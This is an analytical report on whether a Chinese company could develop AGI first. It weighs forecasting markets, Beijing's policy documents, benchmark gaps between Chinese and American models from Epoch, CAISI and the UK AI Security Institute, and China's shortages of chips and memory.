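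On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is about companies. Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* tracks a contract on the betting site Polymarket about LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* is about which country will first have economic growth above 30% a year. The most quoted individual estimate is from Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, who gave it at the Beijing conference where Tang Jie spoke.

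| What the forecast is about | Date | Probability | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the first AGI | June 2026 | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6%, "Other" 10.5% | 78 forecasters on Metaculus |
| First AGI comes from a government project | October 2026 | 11% | 97 forecasters on Metaculus |
| Chinese company tops LMArena's overall text ranking by the end of 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 8% | Polymarket, with about $10,800 traded |
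| First country with growth above 30% a year | November 2025 | United States 38%, China 22% | 24 traders on Manifold |
| Chinese company overtakes the American leaders within three to five years | January 2026 | Under 20% | Justin Lin |

Metaculus comes closest to answering the question. In June 2026, its forecasters gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81% chance of being first, up from 74% in an earlier count with 61 forecasters. That leaves at most 19% for all Chinese developers combined, and some of it must belong to other American companies such as xAI and Meta. A few dozen volunteers are a small sample, and they won't know for years whether they were right. They may also know more about American companies than Chinese ones. But Metaculus users haven't dismissed China. They put the chance of a frontier Chinese model before 2027 at 81%, and *Will there be a frontier Chinese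 AI model before 2027?* has since resolved as "yes".

The leaderboard bet is much easier to settle but is weaker evidence about AGI. State of AI Report had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard, and it counted Kimi K3's first place in web development as a success, while noting that the lead was on one task and not overall. The Polymarket contract requires first place on the overall text ranking. No Chinese model had taken and held that place when State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* was last updated.

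Asked about the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders, Lin replied "Below 20 percent" and added that even 20 was "already very optimistic", according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. He reasoned that American computing resources are ten to a hundred times larger, according to OODA Loop's *China AI has less than 20% chance to exceed US*. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reports the estimate more narrowly, as the chance of leapfrogging the leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs". That narrower estimate would not cover other ways a Chinese company could get ahead, such as an American pause.

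Lin was talking about overtaking companies, not about AGI, and his estimate only covers the period up to somewhere between early 2029 and early 2031. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, so about half of the probability lay beyond that date. Lin's estimate is more credible because he sells Chinese models and has no obvious reason to belittle them. But Chinese developers want more chips, and complaining about a shortage may help them get some.

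Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models were only "months" behind, according to a CNBC report copied into the investors' forum thread *Alibaba and other Chinese tech*. His remark describes the current gap and doesn't predict who will win. Hassabis also runs the laboratory that Metaculus forecasters consider the favourite. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went much further in November 2025, saying that "China is going to win the AI race". He soon qualified this, saying that China was just behind America and that it was vital for America to win. Both statements suited Nvidia's aim of getting permission to sell more chips to China.

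## Whether China is trying to build AGI

The founders of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. It is much less clear whether the Communist Party's leaders share that aim, and their choices affect how many chips and how much money the companies can get.

### The case that China is running other races

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They say that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and regard today's models as a promising step that probably won't lead to AGI. China's top leaders haven't made AGI a national target and may not want it. They want AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, so their policies focus on getting large and small firms to use it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a big investment in anything like the Manhattan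 Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because people who believe it may start one.

According to Brookings, Chinese developers compete instead on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE, for example, have launched a smartphone with an assistant that operates apps by itself. Three Chinese robotaxi services are expanding in cities around the world, and several robotics firms are racing to make thousands of humanoid robots. The government supports the same priorities through its AI Plus initiative, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care, and its latest five-year plan, which makes embodied AI a target industry.

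In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Chan gives three reasons why Beijing is less preoccupied with AGI than Washington. Many people in China doubt that adding compute to today's kind of model will produce AGI. They also don't expect the first country to build it to have a permanent advantage. At a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes improve on it, giving electric cars as an example. Finally, Chinese officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, which, as Chan puts it, nobody "won". AI Plus closely resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 initiative to spread internet use through the economy.

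If Yao is right, a country that comes second loses little and has no strong reason to rush. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, similarly argues that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to competitors.

This case has less independent support than it seems to. Chan works at Brookings, and his testimony to Congress makes the same argument as the Brookings article in much the same words. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the United States to cooperate with China on AI risks, a position that is easier to defend if China isn't racing to build AGI.

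### What the official documents contain

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has been moving up Beijing's agenda since 2017 and is now an explicit goal. It cites many of the same documents that Chan uses to argue the opposite. The Politburo in the table is the Party's top decision-making body.

| Document or meeting | Wording on general AI |
|---|---|
| State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | One mention of AGI, in a phrase about "data-driven" mathematical models and theories |
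| Politburo study session, October 2018 | No use of the term; Xi urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted frontiers |
| Politburo meeting, 2023 | The official summary used the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
| Beijing city government's measures, May 2023 | A call for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems |
| Shanghai's notice on general AI, April 2025 | Five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence |
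| Politburo study session, April 2025 | No mention of AGI; Xi said China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI |
| State Council's AI Plus plan, August 2025 | No direct mention of AGI; milestones for AI in 2027, 2030 and 2035 |

The Jamestown Foundation's interpretation of AI Plus is the weakest part of its case. The plan promotes AI agents and large scientific models, which the foundation calls "AGI-adjacent". It concludes from this that the State Council has "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". By that standard, almost any policy to promote modern AI would count as a plan to build AGI.

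The 2023 Politburo summary is better evidence, and Chan may dismiss it too easily. He points to a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which explained general AI as the opposite of specialised AI that can do only one task. But the article also calls it "strong AI" and describes a system close to AGI, one that generalises as people do and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. Its main example, however, is a system that combines text, images and speech, which ordinary chatbots can now do.

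Local governments use the term "AGI" freely, often for ordinary industrial policy. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest for over 120 businesses in December 2023. Anhui province co-hosted another that month, with more than 300 teams, and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects in the province. Chan finds that local governments use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably in their policy documents.

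The Jamestown Foundation argues more persuasively that wide use and frontier research support each other. It says wide use brings in revenue and keeps the Party popular, while breakthroughs give China control of core technology. A government can want both, so Beijing's promotion of AI in factories isn't evidence that it has no interest in AGI.

### State-backed research on other routes

Some state-funded institutes are explicitly trying to build AGI. The city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, was a leading computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Chongqing has a similar institute, and the University of Science and Technology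 of China opened an AGI research centre in early 2026.

China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The work includes brain-inspired AI, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI, as well as large language models like DeepSeek's. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues describe a nationwide move towards embodiment, in both virtual and physical environments, backed by government policy. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese approach to self-improving AI that also relies on embodiment. American laboratories hope that their models will write better code for the next models, whereas an embodied system would improve by acting and learning from the results.

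Brookings treats China's robots as evidence that the country is competing for something other than AGI, while CSET treats embodied AI as one of China's routes to AGI. If CSET is right, a factory that installs thousands of humanoid robots is both using AI and collecting the experience an embodied AGI would need.

The other routes could matter a lot if large language models stop improving. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western developers might then struggle to switch to another approach. So far, though, China's strongest models have come from companies that use the same basic method as American companies. The embodied route doesn't dominate Chinese policy thinking either. According to *American Affairs*, perhaps the most influential view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, as Kai-Fu Lee did in *AI Superpowers*.

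CNAS takes a position between those of Chan and the Jamestown Foundation. It considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that the approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be. This view fits the documents and institutes better than the view that China is secretly racing to build AGI or the view that it is completely indifferent.

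### Signs of a state sprint

How a government uses scarce resources is better evidence of its aims than the words it chooses. Chan suggests three changes that would show Beijing had begun to race for AGI.

If China were trying to build AGI, it would import as many advanced chips as it could. Instead, when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chip makers. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still saw a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his government's chip policy at the time, but his remark fits Beijing's earlier limits on imports.

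**It would centralise computing power.** Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. China is building a national computing network, but this is a long-term project to make better use of scattered data centres. In January 2026 Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" effort on technology and warned provincial governments against reckless spending. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that earlier spending had left data centres with idle capacity.

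**It would stop companies from publishing their best models.** Beijing has instead promoted open-source AI at home and abroad. Anthropic reports that some Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary, but this doesn't show a change in state policy, since a company might do that to earn more money.

These signs are good evidence against a sprint, but not against a slower pursuit. A government that expects AGI in 15 years might sensibly turn down American chips now to build an industry that can make its own. Chan also argues that if Beijing were hiding an AGI programme, it would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI in public. That isn't conclusive, because a secret project could exist while founders kept talking. But such a project would need a huge number of chips, so turning them down would be odd.

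### What Chinese leaders said in 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. He also compared it to a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026). He wanted AI to stay "under human control" and said its development should not be a "solo performance by a single country", as Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports. China has an interest in that position because it would gain if chip restrictions were removed.

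Beijing responded with hostility to calls for a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI developers to slow down and Washington to keep its chip restrictions on China. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, a top security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political and ideological security. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes no Chinese official accepting or rejecting a slowdown itself. Guo and the *Global Times* objected to the accompanying attempt to contain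 China.

The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese accounts of Xi's later remarks don't suggest that he had adopted superintelligence as a goal. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that he presented cooperation on AI as a source of economic growth at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 November. The next day he told Trump that the two countries should ensure that "AI remains under human control", in the words of China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

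A leader can sincerely want humans to control AI and still want his country to build AGI. But a system that nobody can reliably control is unattractive to a ruling party that worries about hostile forces.

### What the companies want and what they can afford

The founders' statements are much clearer than the government's. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI," using the English abbreviation. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot AI after his ambition to reach AGI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says the company was founded to find out what AGI is, not just to make money. MiniMax is trying to reach AGI with models that handle several kinds of input.

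Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went furthest in a presentation in autumn 2025. He described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said the industry now regards it as a certainty. He expects AI to then surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself, so the weaker translation of the Chinese term doesn't fit his use of it, at least.

Such statements also help a company recruit researchers and attract investors, and Alibaba sells the computing power that other AI developers need. A founder who talks about AGI may still spend most of the budget on a shopping assistant. Chan notes that Chinese executives don't give the very short timelines for AGI that American ones do. In 2025, a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years.

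The Chinese companies differ from their American competitors more clearly in funding than in ambition. In the United States, the belief that AGI is near supports high share prices and enormous spending on data centres, so promising to build AGI helps a company raise the money to attempt it. Chinese developers have less capital, and export controls limit what they can buy with it. According to Brookings, this makes it nearly impossible for them to compete directly on compute. Many give their models away and charge for integration and support. A company that depends on that income has to spend much of it on what customers want now, even if its founder would rather spend it on AGI.

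### Why low state priority doesn't settle who will be first

None of the leading American laboratories began as a government AGI programme. OpenAI, for example, built ChatGPT with private money. A Chinese company could likewise build AGI even if the Politburo were focused on manufacturing. CNAS evidently doesn't rule out China building AGI first, since it advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if that happens.

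State priorities probably matter more in China than in the United States, however, because American laboratories could replace government money with private investment and buy the best chips available. Chinese laboratories can't do either as easily, and Beijing has worsened their chip shortage by limiting imports of the H200. If AGI were its overriding aim, it would presumably have let them buy more. Beijing's other priorities therefore make China less likely to build AGI first, but they don't rule it out.

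AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an "aggressive fast follower". Following costs less because the leader has already paid to find out which methods work. Yao is confident that Chinese teams can copy a proven method, but copying would only get them a close second. To be first, they would have to find the last step themselves, or the leader would have to stop.

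Beijing could also change its mind if AGI began to look imminent, and then direct far more money and chips to its best laboratories, but it couldn't quickly produce the advanced chips that China lacks. The effect of a late decision would depend mostly on how far behind DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others were by then.

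## How far Chinese models trail American ones

On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as the best American models of four to eight months earlier. Some published gaps are much smaller, including one of 3% that a Chinese state newspaper reported in October. The figures differ mainly because the tests measure different things and testers calculate the gap from scores in different ways.

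### Turning scores into months

To measure the lag, testers first have to put models from different years on the same scale. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because new models soon score close to 100% on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a general ability for each model, choosing the values that best predict the models' actual scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and a good score counts for more on a hard test than on an easy one.

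Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

A lag measured just after a big Chinese release will usually be smaller than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, came out on 16 July 2026 and has 157.3 points in Epoch AI's data from 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 in February, and the first American model clearly ahead of K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 points on 5 March. By Epoch's rule, K3 was about 4.4 months behind on the day of its release. The day before, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was about seven months. No Chinese developer had beaten K3 by 1 September, so the lag had grown to almost six months.

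The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and K3's lag at release would be 5.3 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top.

Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the two lines, which smooths out the jumps. In July, scaling01 used this method and found a lag of 6.1 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months when K3 is matched with the American models closest to it on the index. Both results used a preliminary score for K3 that was almost two points lower than Epoch's later one.

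These figures are all backward-looking. The time China will need to match today's best American model has to be forecast, and it can be much longer than the current lag if the leader has just made a large jump. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, and scaling01's trend line projects that a Chinese model will match it in March 2027, 11 months later.

### Epoch's record since 2023

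In its main study of the two countries, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023.

The newest models in that study are from December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released almost eight months earlier. In Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built all 13 models that set a new record in those scores between September 2024 and June 2026.

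Revised scores can change a lag considerably, however. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored higher than every American model then available except o1, which OpenAI had released in full only a month earlier. By Epoch's rule, that makes the lag about one month, well below the four-month minimum in the original study. Averages over several years are more reliable than any single reading.

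A separate Epoch AI study compares open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the study is also a rough guide to the national gap. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Epoch used a lenient test for whether an open model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and an open model passed if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

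### Tests by the American and British governments

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI-testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were held-out tests, whose questions are unpublished so that developers can't train on them. These were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in a different programming language.

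| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
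| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Almost all of its deficit came from cybersecurity and the two held-out tests.

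CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that resembles Epoch's. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI weighted the five fields equally and rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800.

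DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old, while CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of results could be accurate, since DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, whereas CAISI fixed its list before it knew the results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that it was running the model properly.

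Epoch's index also puts V4 Pro less than a point below GPT-5. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points higher than it and was only about five months behind the American models. So eight months may be the right estimate for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole. CAISI thinks it is about right for both, because its trend lines, which draw on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, show a typical American lead of roughly that length.

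The British government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in cybersecurity, but it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though the institute has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence.

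The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a second benchmark, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the second benchmark, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

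K3 was much better than the previous month's best open-weight model but still far behind the leaders. The American models had made some of their largest gains in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. A four-month lag can therefore mean a big difference in ability if the leader advanced most in those months.

### Why other measures show near parity

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that in March the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The comparison uses ratings from the LMArena leaderboard, where users choose between two models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 with 1,503 points, according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

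A percentage lead in Arena ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions. The American lead was also larger in March 2026, when Stanford considered the gap "effectively closed", than in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%. The two countries traded first place several times between those dates.

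Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial-data company's research arm, put the gap at about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The article names no benchmark for these figures. It also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who said that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

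The difference between 2.7% and eight months looks like a contradiction, but working through the two scales removes most of it.

On Arena, a 2.7% lead is a gap of about 39 points. The probability that a voter prefers a model *d* points ahead of another is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 39-point gap, voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one 56% of the time.

On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. Since 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, 460 points multiply them by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect depends on how hard the task is:

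- If V4 Pro solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time.
- If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.
- If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time.

A 56% preference and a 12.5-fold difference in odds can both be accurate, because the first is about whether a voter likes an answer and the second is about whether a model solves a problem. People who ask only for things that both models can do will barely notice the difference and may choose between them on style, but anyone who needs the hardest tasks done will notice it immediately. Nobody can convert Arena points into CAISI points, or say that CAISI found a gap 12 times as large as Stanford's.

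The two comparisons also involve different models. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6, the American model in Stanford's comparison, by only 199 points, a threefold difference in odds. The rest of the 460-point gap is the lead over Opus 4.6 held by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4 Pro came out.

Performance on difficult tasks is more relevant to who builds AGI first, because making a model slightly more pleasant to talk to won't produce AGI.

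Kimi K3's results vary just as much from test to test. In July Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, three behind Claude Fable 5 and third overall. scaling01 calculated from the same index that K3 was only about 1.5 months behind. But agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, made up 58% of the index. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 took first place in web development, 48 points ahead of Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored only about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic got close to 90%.

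### The standing in late November 2026

The gap on Artificial Analysis's index had apparently widened considerably by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese one. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. These scores come from a news site's account of the index, so a little caution is warranted.

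The American lead on the index grew from three points in July to 18 in November, but Artificial Analysis changed the test in between. On 4 September it added harder and more realistic tasks, dropped a science benchmark that had become too easy, and gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming". The index now has four equally weighted parts (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

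Scores from before and after the changes aren't comparable. Three days before the September revision, Artificial Analysis had given Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, one point more than its successor got in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 10 points less than K3 had in July, almost certainly because the tests were harder and not because the model was worse. The 18-point lead is a real result on the current version, but it isn't possible to tell how much of the widening came from better American models and how much from tests that are harder for Chinese models.

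Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Its journalist thinks the national gap has probably widened since then, and could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to distil American models. In China Daily in October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at only two to three months. Epoch's estimate is the best of the three because anyone can inspect its method, though both of the models it compares had been overtaken by late November.

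### Objections to the measurements

CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the American export controls on chips, and those controls look effective if Chinese models lag far behind. Its report on V4 Pro doesn't read like propaganda, though. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It also published its scoring method and most of its results. British testers worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3, although Britain is an American ally and so isn't neutral.

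The more serious problem is that CAISI itself developed two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst. One of them, PortBench, is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it is fair. The best answer to this objection is V4 Pro's result on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent non-profit. V4 Pro scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6, although DeepSeek's own results had shown the two models as roughly equal. One benchmark can't establish an eight-month lag, but this result supports CAISI's claim that V4 Pro was weaker than DeepSeek's figures suggested.

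Publishing the tests would make them easier to check, but developers could then train on them. A company that practises on public benchmarks can raise its scores without improving its model as much at other work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers concentrate harder on the public ones. If so, estimates based mostly on public benchmarks understate the lag. American developers practise on public tests too, so the size of the error depends on how much more Chinese developers do it, which nobody has measured precisely. Another possible explanation is that the private tests happen to cover skills that Chinese developers have neglected.

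Language could bias some results the other way. The Artificial Analysis index is in English, and Yu said Chinese models can have an advantage on tasks in Chinese. A Chinese version might show a smaller gap in writing or general knowledge, though it would presumably make less difference to mathematics and programming.

All of these studies also leave out models that American developers are holding back, sometimes for months. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, although scaling01 notes that this may not have been the final version. Using Anthropic's test results, scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. The first public model at that level, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out on 23 April. When a Chinese model reaches 161, its lag will therefore be two months shorter if measured from the first public release than if measured from Anthropic's first use of Mythos.

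Chinese companies also wait to release finished models, so these delays distort the measured lag only if one side waits longer. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, the true lag in building models is two months longer than the published one. American companies probably do wait longer, and scaling01 guesses that their more thorough safety testing alone could add about a month.

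## Access to chips and computing power

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, many of them American. The final training run of a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips at once, so a laboratory with a tenth as many has to train a smaller model or take about ten times as long. Before that run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training on smaller models. These tests also require chips, so a shortage slows research too.

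In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the theoretical computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

### From lithography machines to finished chips

Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and expose each layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Chan told Congress that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but that commercial use is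 probably years away.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. In a study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage until at least 2030.

Defects make it hard to compensate by building bigger chips. If 70% of small phone processors work, only 12% of processors six times the size would work at the same density of defects. That is probably why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made the two processors inside its 2026 chip about 40% smaller than those in the previous one. Huawei had obtained many of the older processors from TSMC by buying about $500 million of wafers through a front company.

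AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Analysts expect it to go from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028.

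Epoch AI considers memory the tightest constraint on Huawei in 2026, but Chan told Congress in April that the tightest constraint was factory capacity for advanced processors. The memory Huawei is using supports Epoch's view. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, half use a slower type of memory, about 430,000 use stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese HBM.

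Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 at the less precise 4-bit calculations that developers increasingly use. Nvidia will also make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026. That puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's share is less than 4%, and Epoch thinks it could be 6% at most.

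### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Chips training the same model must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 in the same way, and its next system, which Huawei planned to ship by the end of 2026, links 8,192.

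Huawei can't give thousands of chips full-speed connections to one another, so it arranges them in tiers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data travelling between distant chips shares connections that may be congested. The arrangement works well if software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. It suits the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers favour, because the parts of these models can be spread over many chips and exchange only very small messages.

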